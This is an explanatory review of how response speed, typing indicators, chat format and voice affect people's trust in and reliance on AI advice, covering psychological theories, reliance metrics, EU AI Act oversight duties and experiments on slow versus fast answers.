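# How response speed, chat format, typing indicators and voice affect human oversight of AI

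## Interface cues, human oversight and how reliance on AI is measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces and can correct it, overrule it or switch it off. That person uses the system through an interface, such as a chat window, a search page, a form with a recommendation in it or a voice on a phone. Designers decide how fast an answer appears and what it looks or sounds like. Even when those decisions don't change the content of the answer, they can change how readily people believe it, and so how often they notice its errors.

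An AI system might wrongly state that a certain painkiller is safe to combine with alcohol. One person reads the sentence in an article that loads at once. Another types the question into a chat window, watches a typing indicator for a few seconds, and gets the same sentence as a reply. The wait and the indicator carry no information about whether the claim is true, but they could equally make the second person more or less likely to believe it. Either way, the interface would have changed the quality of the checking without any change in the model. Psychologists offer several reasons why this might happen, many of them based on habits people carry over from talking to each other. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does happen, and the answer depends a good deal on what the experimenter measures.

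### The cues

An interface cue is any feature of an answer's delivery, such as its speed, layout or voice, that is not part of its content. Response latency is the time between a user's request and the first visible or audible reply. For language models, which produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), the usual measure is time to first token. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the time between sending a prompt and the first generated token appearing on the screen. It doesn't include the rest of the reply, which usually streams in piece by piece. Tan and colleagues kept the streaming speed at 25 tokens per second for everyone, so their groups differed only in the initial wait. In ordinary use, a slow product may differ from a fast one in both the initial wait and the streaming speed.

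A typing indicator, such as moving dots, shows that a reply is on its way. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, count typing indicators and word-by-word output among the visual cues that contribute to an illusion of human-like behaviour, and they suggest that designers revise or reduce them where the use warrants it. Some systems also show visible reasoning, step-by-step text that the interface presents as the model's thinking, before or beside the answer. In chat format, information that could have been given as an article or a list comes as a reply in a dialogue. A spoken voice adds pace, pitch and accent. Any of these may raise social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being.

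A commercial chatbot's reply can be delayed, streamed and conversational at once, so a simple comparison between a chatbot and a web page cannot show which of these cues caused any difference.

A forced pause is a wait that the interface imposes after it shows the advice and before it lets the user enter a decision. The user can check the advice during this pause, unlike during ordinary latency, when the advice has not yet appeared.

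### Oversight and Article 14

An overseer has to notice an error and be able to act on it. A benefits clerk, for example, has to recognize that a refusal is wrong and have the power to reverse it. Interface cues mostly affect whether the overseer notices errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but not every chatbot. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and it mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools" as part of the design. The people overseeing it must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which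 the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

Researchers documented automation bias in aviation well before language models. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why. They mainly object to how the Act assigns responsibility. The provider, which develops the system, must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias appears at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, where workload, training and fatigue all contribute. The provider does control the interface, so how output is delivered is one of the few causes of automation bias within its reach. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat a warning notice as enough, and argue that courts and standard-setters should read the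 duty as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. They also warn that people who are given too many warnings may start discounting correct output.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them. The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the product-safety laws of Annex I. Both dates appear in the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any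 case.

How an authority would test compliance is still unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that a stop button and a warning exist, but not that anyone catches errors. Testing that requires someone to decide what to count.

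### Trust, belief and behaviour

Trust is a person's stated confidence in a system. Researchers usually measure it with rating-scale items such as "I think I can trust the AI." A credibility rating is narrower, scoring how accurate or believable a person finds a particular piece of information. Discernment, unlike trust and credibility, depends on whether the information is correct. It is the gap between the credibility people give to correct information and the credibility they give to incorrect information. For example, if people rate a system's correct answers 5 out of 7 on average and its wrong answers 3, and a warmer voice raises both scores by one point, credibility rises but discernment stays at two points. These ratings don't show whether people would act any differently.

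Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance strictly as observable behaviour, distinct from trust. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser but turn down a particular suggestion. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, and appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

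People's stated reliance on an AI system is only loosely related to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between stated reliance and the tendency to follow the system's recommendations, which means stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings therefore provide some information about behaviour, but they are a poor substitute for observing it. The correlation also doesn't show whether stated reliance is related to how well people judge which recommendations to follow.

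*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a change in reliance on AI that did not show up in trust ratings. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI whose advice was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Some heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while others heard that it was life-threatening and that £4.50 was at risk. Median trust in the AI was 3.38 in both groups, and the high-stakes group was no more accurate, but it followed the AI's wrong advice more often. The sample was small and the effect modest.

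### Deciding twice

To observe reliance directly, most researchers use the judge-advisor experiment, a design from older work on human advice. The participant, as judge, first decides alone, then sees the advice and either keeps or changes the first answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used some version of this sequence.

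Schemmer and colleagues used hotel reviews, half of them fake. Participants read a review, judged whether it was genuine, and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's verdict and judged again. Some participants also saw the words that most influenced the verdict highlighted. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on eight and wrong on eight.

The first decision matters because agreement proves nothing. If a person thinks a review is fake, the AI says fake, and the final answer is fake, the person may have relied on the AI or ignored it. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, who ran the design with people telling colds from influenza and dengue fever, leave such cases out for this reason, as do Schemmer and colleagues. That leaves the disagreements, and from them Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios:

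- Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. A low score on the first indicates underreliance, and a low score on the second indicates overreliance. The second ratio matters more for oversight because it covers the cases in which the AI makes a mistake that the person can recognise.

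An invented example shows why the two must be kept separate. A person makes a series of yes-or-no decisions with each of two interfaces, A and B, which give identical advice in different ways. With each interface, the person and the AI disagree 30 times. The AI is right in 20 of those cases and the person is right in the other 10.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (20 cases) | 14 | 17 |
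| Keeps a correct answer against wrong advice (10 cases) | 7 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 14/20 = 0.70 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Relative self-reliance | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Correct final decisions (30 cases) | 21 | 21 |
| Times the person ends up with the AI's answer (30 cases) | 17 | 23 |

Total accuracy is 21 out of 30 with both interfaces. But the person catches four of the AI's ten errors with B, compared with seven with A, and these three extra losses from bad advice cancel the three extra gains from good advice. The number of times the person follows the AI rises from 17 to 23, but this count doesn't show that half of the increase consists of mistakes.

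The tie also depends on the mix of cases. If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and the ratios stay the same, accuracy on the disagreements is 0.70 with interface A for any *p*, and 0.85*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) with interface B. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, as here. With a better model, say *p* = 0.9, accuracy with B rises to about 0.81, although the person is no better at catching errors. A company that chose its interface by total accuracy would therefore tend to favour interfaces that encourage deference as its models improved.

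B is the better tool if all errors are equally harmful and the aim is to get the most decisions right. Schemmer and colleagues note that when an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the sensible policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. The case for oversight depends on errors that people can detect, some of which do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. To find out whether a person would stop such an error, evaluators have to look at relative self-reliance, because neither total accuracy nor average trust measures it. Average trust can also stay flat while behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting words raised relative AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87%, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while mean trust was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

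Trade-offs like the invented one also appear in real data. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The margins of error were wide, from about 1% to 25% for the drop in self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder trade-off. Adding explanations to AI advice improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of cases) than without (40.0%).

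The ratios exclude cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, although an overseer who misses the error in such a case has still failed. Raees and Papangelis describe an older way of counting that includes these cases as overreliance, and Johnson's overreliance figure also includes them. "Overreliance" can therefore refer to different fractions in different papers.

The design also works poorly for live conversation. A person who asks a chatbot a question may have no first answer to record, and Ibrahim and colleagues observe that reliance in a chat builds up over many turns, with no single moment when the user accepts or rejects the advice. A reply can also be partly right, and the user may keep only part of it. For conversations, the researchers propose planting known errors in the chatbot's replies and tracking whether users check those replies.

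## Theories of why delay, conversation and voice change belief

Discernment depends on belief in both correct and incorrect answers. A theory of why interface cues change belief therefore helps with oversight only if it predicts the effect on both. Most of the theories originally explained how people judge paintings, travel websites or each other, so applying them to an AI's mistakes takes some extrapolation.

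### Delay as a sign of effort

The effort heuristic is a rule of thumb by which people judge how good something is partly by how much work they think went into it. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed it in 2004. In one of their experiments, people judged two paintings by the same artist, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half were told that the first had taken four hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and to estimate a higher price for it. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

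Another of their experiments, on medieval arms and armour, is closer to checking an AI's answer. Participants thought more highly of a piece when told that the smith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurry. With a chatbot, users would treat the wait as a sign of effort, and it should affect their opinion of an answer most when they are least able to judge it directly. This effect doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a delay should improve users' opinion of a wrong answer about as much as a right one, unless the error is obvious.

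The effort heuristic does not always hold. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They reproduced the result for paintings, but their first attempt at a companion experiment with a poem failed and their second gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that the inference from effort to quality depends on whether people have in mind that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. The inference can also reverse, as in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, where students gave amateur drawings lower marks for creativity when they believed the maker had worked hard on them. Someone who thinks a good model should know the answer straight away might likewise rate an answer lower after a long wait.

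Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, studied how people judge a service when they can see its work while they wait. They had 266 people search for a flight on a simulated travel site. One group got the results immediately. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a running list of the sites being searched. Everyone got the same flights and prices. People who saw the list rated the value of the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar, and ratings fell gradually as the wait grew. In a second experiment, people tried an instant site and a slower one, then chose between them. When the slower site displayed its work, 62% preferred it with a 30-second wait and 63% with a 60-second wait. When it showed only a bar, 42% and 23% did.

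A wait with no visible work was therefore mostly a drawback, which weakens the view that time alone adds credit. A typing indicator falls between a bare wait and a display of work, because it shows that a reply is coming but not what the work consists of. Streamed text shows more, since in a chatbot the display of work is the answer itself, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Worth the Wait*. They therefore predict that an answer that unfolds on screen will do better than the same answer shown all at once, but that unfolding more slowly will add nothing. They also allow that the same pattern could have a more ordinary explanation, because text that arrives at a readable pace is easier to follow, while people skim a finished block.

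It is less clear that the labour illusion affects belief at all. Buell and Norton traced it to gratitude. People who saw the display felt that the site was working hard for them and valued the service more in return. The number of sites they thought it had searched did not explain the effect. Participants who saw a list of about 100 sites before a plain 30-second wait gave the highest estimate, an average of 53 sites compared with 28 for those who saw the running display, yet they valued the service less. Gratitude gives people a reason to use a service again, but little reason to believe what it tells them, such as that a painkiller is safe with alcohol.

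In their last experiment, a simulated dating site returned a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. When the photograph was attractive, a 15-second wait with visible work scored 4.06 against 3.34 for an instant result, a marginally significant difference. When it was unattractive, the wait with visible work scored lower, at 2.47 against 3.24. People blamed a service that appeared to work hard and did badly. They could see from the photograph that the result was bad, whereas someone reading a false statement has to notice that it is false. Visible effort should therefore lead users to rate an answer lower if they notice an error in it and higher if they don't.

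### Delay as a bad sign, or as time to think

Judee Burgoon's expectancy violations theory dates from 1978 and concerns communication between people. EBSCO's *Expectancy Violations Theory* lists its three core concepts: what a person expects, whether a breach of that expectation seems good or bad, and how rewarding the other party is to deal with. The textbook site A First Look notes that an expectation here is a prediction, not a wish. Under this theory, the effect of a ten-second wait depends on how long the user thought the job would take.

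*Thought Calibration*, by Kupor, Tormala and colleagues, linked that dependence to the difficulty of the decision. Participants read about Ted, who chose between two microwaves after either 30 seconds or nearly ten minutes of thought. When the microwaves differed in many ways, participants thought the slow decision was better. When the microwaves differed only in colour, participants slightly favoured the fast decision, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reversal was clearer in a second experiment, about a blackjack player. When he had a tricky hand of 15, participants were more willing to take his future advice if he had thought hard. When he had a hand of 5, where taking another card is obviously right, they were more willing if he hadn't.

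If this applies to machines, a delay harms trust when the task looks easy for a machine. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) gives this explanation for its results with forecasting algorithms. Expectations are less clear for chatbots, because their makers now sell slow "reasoning" modes as the more accurate option. A wait might lower trust in a reply about a capital city and raise trust in one about a contract. The theory predicts the same effect whether the reply is right or wrong. But if a model makes more mistakes on hard questions, delay would increase trust in the replies most likely to be wrong.

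One test with computer agents supports only part of the theory. In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory to Communication*, Burgoon, Moody and colleagues (2016) studied people making decisions with embodied agents, computer characters with a human-like form. Pleasant surprises had some benefits, but unpleasant surprises did no more harm than unpleasant behaviour people had expected. By analogy, people might still penalise a system for being slow even if they expected it to be.

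A delay could also matter without signalling anything, by giving people time to think. Designers use the term "positive friction" for a small, deliberate slowdown that interrupts automatic responses. Tan and colleagues connect this with older work on pacing, which holds that users match a system's pace, so very short waits rush them into mistakes. This is the only account of delay that directly predicts better discernment, meaning that belief in wrong answers should fall while belief in right ones holds steady or rises. The prediction is much stronger for a forced pause than for ordinary latency, because during ordinary latency the user can at best form an opinion before the answer arrives.

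### Conversation and the habits it triggers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply to computers the social rules they follow with each other. They tested this by repeating social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In the best-known case, people worked with a computer and then rated it. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different computer or on paper, much as people soften their criticism to someone's face.

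Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people showed politeness, reciprocity and gender stereotyping towards computers, and argued that people apply these social rules "mindlessly", out of habit. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, reported that 48 participants responded to a computer "personality" created with only a few cues as they would to a similar human one. Because people tend to be polite to computers, they will probably rate a chatbot's answers too generously when the chatbot itself asks for the rating.

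The theory that people treat computers as social actors (CASA) may be out of date. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, disputes that it still holds for the kind of machine on which Nass and colleagues based it. If people stopped responding socially to desktop computers because they grew familiar with them, the same could happen with chatbots, although chatbots give far more social cues than a text screen did in 1995.

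People can be polite to a machine without believing it. One possible reason they also believe it is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, the convention that people in a conversation try to say only what is true. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, suggest that a spoken reply, or one that appears as if someone were typing it, leads people to expect this, while a static encyclopedia entry does not. They also expected social presence to raise credibility. Both ideas predict more belief in everything the chatbot produces. The researchers did expect larger effects for partly inaccurate text, but their specific prediction that a typed-out chat would reduce discernment came from an unplanned finding in their first experiment more than from theory.

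S. Shyam Sundar's more general MAIN model describes how cues from four kinds of interface feature (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability) can trigger mental shortcuts about credibility. One of these shortcuts is the machine heuristic. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) summarises it as the assumption that what a computer produces is more objective than what a person produces, and free of hidden motives.

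Animated dots and a chatty tone make a system seem more like a person, which should increase belief if people respond to social presence but reduce it if they rely on the machine heuristic. A chat window has both human and machine cues, so the MAIN model can fit almost any result unless the experimenter predicts beforehand which shortcut will have the stronger effect. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero mention a third possibility, that people believe language models because the writing is clear and grammatical. That may be true of chatbots in general, but it can't explain a difference between two formats showing identical text.

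### Belief as the starting point

Two further theories hold that people believe by default. In Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest until some cue makes them suspicious. This usually serves them well, because most communication is honest. Daniel Gilbert's Spinozan account goes further. It holds that understanding a claim already means accepting it, whereas Descartes thought the mind first understands a claim and then decides whether to accept it. On Gilbert's account, rejecting a claim is a second step that takes time, attention and mental effort, which a tired or hurried person may not have.

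Checking an answer after initially accepting it matters mainly when the answer is wrong, because checking is then the only protection against a false belief. The theories therefore predict that an interface that rushes or distracts people will raise belief in wrong answers without changing belief in correct ones, which lowers discernment. They differ on what would help. Under truth-default theory, a warning shown before the answer has a good chance of working because it could remove the presumption of honesty. Under the Spinozan account, the same warning helps only readers with attention to spare, and extra time to check would work better.

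Evidence that people online are often too suspicious complicates both theories. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people more often rejected true information than accepted false information. This is consistent with a default of belief, since years of warnings about fake news may have supplied the suspicion that overrides the default in Levine's theory. But a low credibility rating can then reflect general wariness rather than a detected error, and an interface that makes people warier may simply replace overreliance with underreliance.

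### Voice: transience and fluency

According to the transience account, speech is harder to check than text because it disappears as people hear it. A reader who notices something odd can reread earlier sentences, while a listener has to rely on memory or ask for a repeat. Anderl and colleagues used this account to predict that people would find inaccurate information more credible when they heard it than when they read it. Correct information should gain little credibility from being spoken, because rereading it would reveal no errors.

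Processing fluency is how easily people take in a message. Easy processing feels good, and people partly mistake that feeling for a quality of the message. They like clear pictures better than blurry ones, and they find a statement more believable after hearing it several times, even when it is false. Poor sound quality can make speech harder to process. Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, describes an experiment by Walter-Terrill and colleagues in which listeners thought less of a job candidate whose recording was distorted, although they could still understand the words. The listeners were judging a person rather than a fact, but a voice assistant on a bad line might lose credibility in the same way.

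Anderl and colleagues expected speech to be less fluent than text because listeners can't go back. This transience leads to opposite predictions about errors, since lower fluency implies that people believe spoken errors less, but being unable to go back implies that they miss more of them. Both effects could occur at once. In an invented example, people reading text rate correct answers 5 out of 7 and incorrect ones 3. Lower fluency alone might change these ratings to 4.5 and 2.5, leaving discernment, the gap between them, at two points. Transience alone might give 5 and 4. Together they would give 4.5 and 3.5. The average would be 4.0, the same as for text, so an experimenter who looked only at average credibility would conclude that voice makes no difference, even though discernment had halved.

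Researchers can separate the effects of transience and fluency by changing one at a time. A replay button or a transcript removes transience, while adding noise to the recording reduces fluency without making the speech less transient.

The table sets out what each account predicts, other things being equal.

| Account | When it applies | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
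| Effort heuristic | The user takes a wait for work | Believed more | Believed more | Unchanged |
| Labour illusion | The wait comes with a display of work | Believed more | Believed more if the error goes unnoticed, less if noticed | Depends on whether users notice errors |
| Expectancy violation | The wait is too long for an easy task | Believed less | Believed less | Unchanged |
| Time to think | The user spends the wait thinking | Unchanged or believed more | Believed less | Higher |
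| Social rules and Grice's maxim | The answer comes as a reply in a dialogue | Believed more | Believed more | Unchanged |
| Machine heuristic (MAIN model) | The source is plainly a computer | Believed more | Believed more | Unchanged |
| Truth default | Nothing arouses suspicion | Believed | Believed | Low |
| Spinozan account | The user lacks time or attention to check | Unchanged | Believed more | Lower |
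| Transience | The user hears the answer once | Unchanged | Believed more | Lower |
| Fluency | The speech is hard to follow | Believed less | Believed less | Unchanged |

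## Experiments in which people rate fast and slow answers

The effort heuristic predicts that people will rate an answer higher if they had to wait for it, while expectancy violations theory predicts that they will rate a slow answer lower if the task looked easy. Experimenters have found some support for both. In most of these experiments, people give their opinion of an answer or a forecast, so the results are better evidence about trust and credibility than about whether people catch errors.

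### Two, nine or twenty seconds

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test with a modern chatbot. They recruited American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month, and each participant did three short writing tasks with help from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half did "creation" tasks, such as inventing a slogan for school software or writing the missing middle of an article. The rest did "advice" tasks, such as reviewing a memo about a career choice or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing to become an artist. Each participant had the same time to first token in all three tasks, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and could send as many prompts as they liked. After the third task, they rated the assistant's answers as a whole on seven items, each from 1 to 7.

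The 240 people in the final analysis gave higher ratings for thoughtfulness after longer waits. The average was 5.76 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20 seconds, and the 2-second group differed significantly from both others. Usefulness averaged 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9 seconds, while the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. Ratings of trust (on the item "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant"), clarity, relevance and workload did not change significantly with the wait. Participants sent prompts, edited and copied about as often at every speed. The type of task influenced behaviour more, with people sending an average of 6.20 prompts in creation tasks and 5.14 in advice tasks.

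These effects are small. The gap in thoughtfulness between 2 and 20 seconds is about a third of a point, or a third of a standard deviation, on a scale where most people already gave ratings near the top. Tan and colleagues report a partial eta squared of .037 for thoughtfulness and .032 for usefulness, which means latency accounted for 3 to 4% of the variation in the ratings once task type is set aside. They also tested seven ratings, which makes it more likely that at least one would show an effect by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value of about .007, which thoughtfulness just reaches and usefulness, at .028, does not.

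The small effects also make the result for trust hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect that explains about 6% of the variation. If latency changed trust as little as it changed thoughtfulness, the experiment could easily have missed it, so the lack of a detected change does not show that trust stayed the same.

Tan and colleagues excluded one in five otherwise eligible participants (63 people) because their median wait ran more than 20% over the assigned one. The server could delay a reply until the assigned moment, but it couldn't make GPT-4o start any sooner, and network delays added to the wait. The exclusions kept the three conditions distinct, but the rule was much stricter for short waits. It allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and an extra four seconds in the 20-second group. If poor connections or long conversations caused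 the overruns, the people left in the 2-second group may have differed from the other groups in more than their waiting time. The final groups were almost equal in size (79, 80 and 81), but that doesn't rule out such a difference.

Many participants did not notice the delay. About 27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group said they had. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and commented on it, 45% wrote that it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a fault, and one wrote that "the response time made me question if my internet cut off". A pulsing cursor appeared during the wait in every condition, so people could tell that the system hadn't frozen.

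The main limitation for oversight is that Tan and colleagues planted no errors. Nobody can mark a slogan or a kind email as true or false, so the experiment can't show whether waiting made people better or worse at telling good answers from bad ones. It also didn't measure how much people relied on the answers.

Some press accounts overstated the results. A web article titled *The Paradox of Speed* claimed in its headline that slower chatbots "Win User Trust", but trust ratings did not change significantly. According to Washington Square News, New York University's student newspaper, participants consistently rated slower answers as more useful and intelligent "despite identical output". In fact, participants did not rate intelligence, and they did not rate the 20-second answers as significantly more useful than the 2-second ones. The output also varied, because participants sent different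 prompts to the same model. The university's own article, NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, is more careful about trust. It warns that people "may place undue trust in slower systems", but presents this as a possible implication of the ratings, not as something the researchers observed.

### Slow forecasts from people and algorithms

Efendić and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about algorithms in seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants read that a forecast had arrived "immediately" or "after a long pause", or saw the response time in seconds, and then judged the forecast. They did not experience the delay themselves.

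In the first two studies, participants imagined that they were admissions officers predicting how well students would do, or sales officers predicting demand for products. Some got each forecast from a colleague and others from a statistical algorithm called StatCast. Participants thought slow forecasts were more accurate than fast ones when they came from the colleague, but less accurate when they came from StatCast. Efendić and colleagues give standardised differences of −0.11 and −0.14 for StatCast, both smaller in size than the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. The differences for the colleague were 0.25 and 0.15.

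In a third study, with 486 people, speed affected ratings of a colleague much more than ratings of StatCast. People rated a slow colleague 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and a fast one 3.34. They rated StatCast 4.69 when it was slow and 4.91 when it was fast. The question reminded people of the speed each time ("Given your algorithm's delayed response time..."), which may have hinted at what the researchers were testing, but later studies without the reminder gave similar results.

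The same study tested why the two cases differ. Participants thought slowness meant more effort for both the algorithm and the colleague, but 81% said forecasting sales is difficult for a human, and 79% said it is easy for an algorithm. Those who thought a colleague had worked harder rated the forecast as more accurate, whereas with StatCast, perceived effort was unrelated to the accuracy rating. This explains why the extra effort didn't improve people's ratings of a slow algorithm, but not why they rated it lower. Efendić and colleagues can only suggest that slowness may make an algorithm look faulty.

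In one of two later studies on what people would do with a slow forecast, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard the forecasting algorithm StatCast and consult a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow forecast and 3.48 after a fast one. A separate group of 50, who were told nothing about speed, averaged 3.54. A slow forecast therefore seems to have made people more inclined to disregard the algorithm, while a fast one made almost no difference.

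In the other study, 200 people, half British and half American, saw real forecasts for 12 upcoming matches in the Championship, the second tier of English football. The researchers randomly assigned each forecast a displayed response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. Participants then picked three forecasts and earned £0.05 for each one that came true. Of the 600 picks, 381 (63.5%) were fast forecasts, compared with an expected half if speed made no difference. The preference was stronger among the Americans (67.6%), who knew less about the league, than among the British (59.3%). That fits the idea that people rely on speed when they can't judge the content.

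This is the best evidence that response latency changes willingness to rely on an algorithm, but it has weaknesses. The statistical test treated the 600 picks as independent, although each person made three of them. Efendić and colleagues also dropped an exclusion rule they had announced in advance, because it would have removed about half the sample. More importantly, the speeds were random and unrelated to which forecasts would come true, so choosing the fast ones didn't make participants' picks less accurate on average. The study shows that speed affects reliance, but it wasn't designed to test whether speed leads people to accept more bad advice.

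### Novices, virtual characters and moral choices

Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, tested whether people's reactions to a delay depend on their experience with chatbots. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 202 students chatted with a bot that recommended a cheaper mobile phone plan. It replied either in under half a second or after 2.3 seconds on average. Students who had never used a chatbot reported more social presence with the delay (3.80 out of 7, compared with 3.12 without it), while those who had used one reported less (3.74, compared with 4.25).

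Gnewuch and colleagues argue that this happens because novices expect a chat partner to need time to type, while experienced users expect a bot to answer instantly. They did not ask participants what they expected, because the question would have drawn attention to the delay. They also report that the change in social presence affected people's intention to use the bot again, raising it for novices and lowering it for experienced users. However, average intention scores changed little, from 4.20 to 4.34 for novices and from 4.66 to 4.58 for experienced users. Social presence only might affect whether people believe a bot, and participants did not have to judge whether the advice was correct, so the study is useful here mainly for showing that the same short pause can have opposite effects on two groups.

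People talking to virtual characters seem to dislike delay more consistently. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people in virtual reality spoke to nine characters whose lines came from a language model. Each character took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to start speaking. When nothing filled the wait, participants rated the slowest characters as less engaging and less competent than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again. At the end, 31 of the 54 chose a character that had answered in 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite.

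The competence rating also covers reliability and interactivity, because the statement was "This agent was reliable, competent, and interactive", and a slow character is less interactive by definition. Across all conditions, delay accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in that rating and 42% of the variation in ratings of how quick the character seemed. Maslych and colleagues also had some characters fill the gap with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the reply seem quicker at the two longer delays but did not significantly improve any other rating.

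Moral decisions may be an exception to people's preference for quick machines. Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* summarises twelve preregistered experiments with 6,971 people. They appreciated an AI more when it took longer over moral trade-offs, such as the trolley problem, than over non-moral ones with the same structure. The effect disappeared when the slow decision was not moral or involved no trade-off, but it held even when the slowness led to worse outcomes. Yang attributes it mainly to a habit of expecting good people not to make such decisions lightly, which participants carried over to AI, rather than to a belief that the slower AI decided better. If so, people can approve of a slow machine without finding its answer any more credible.

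### Why the results differ

The table puts the main averages from Tan, Efendić and Gnewuch and their colleagues side by side. All are on seven-point scales.

| Task | Rating | Wait | Compared | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with GPT-4o | Thoughtfulness | 2 or 20 seconds, experienced | Between people | 5.76 | 6.11 |
| Writing with GPT-4o | Usefulness | 2 or 9 seconds, experienced | Between people | 6.19 | 6.44 |
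| Sales forecasts by an algorithm | Accuracy | Described in words | Within people | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Football forecasts by an algorithm | Accuracy and persuasiveness | Described in words | Between people | 4.68 | 4.06 |
| Football forecasts with a bonus | Accuracy and persuasiveness | Stated in seconds | Within people | 4.84 | 4.05 |
| Phone-plan chatbot, novices | Social presence | Under 0.5 or about 2.3 seconds, experienced | Between people | 3.12 | 3.80 |
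| Phone-plan chatbot, experienced users | Social presence | Under 0.5 or about 2.3 seconds, experienced | Between people | 4.25 | 3.74 |

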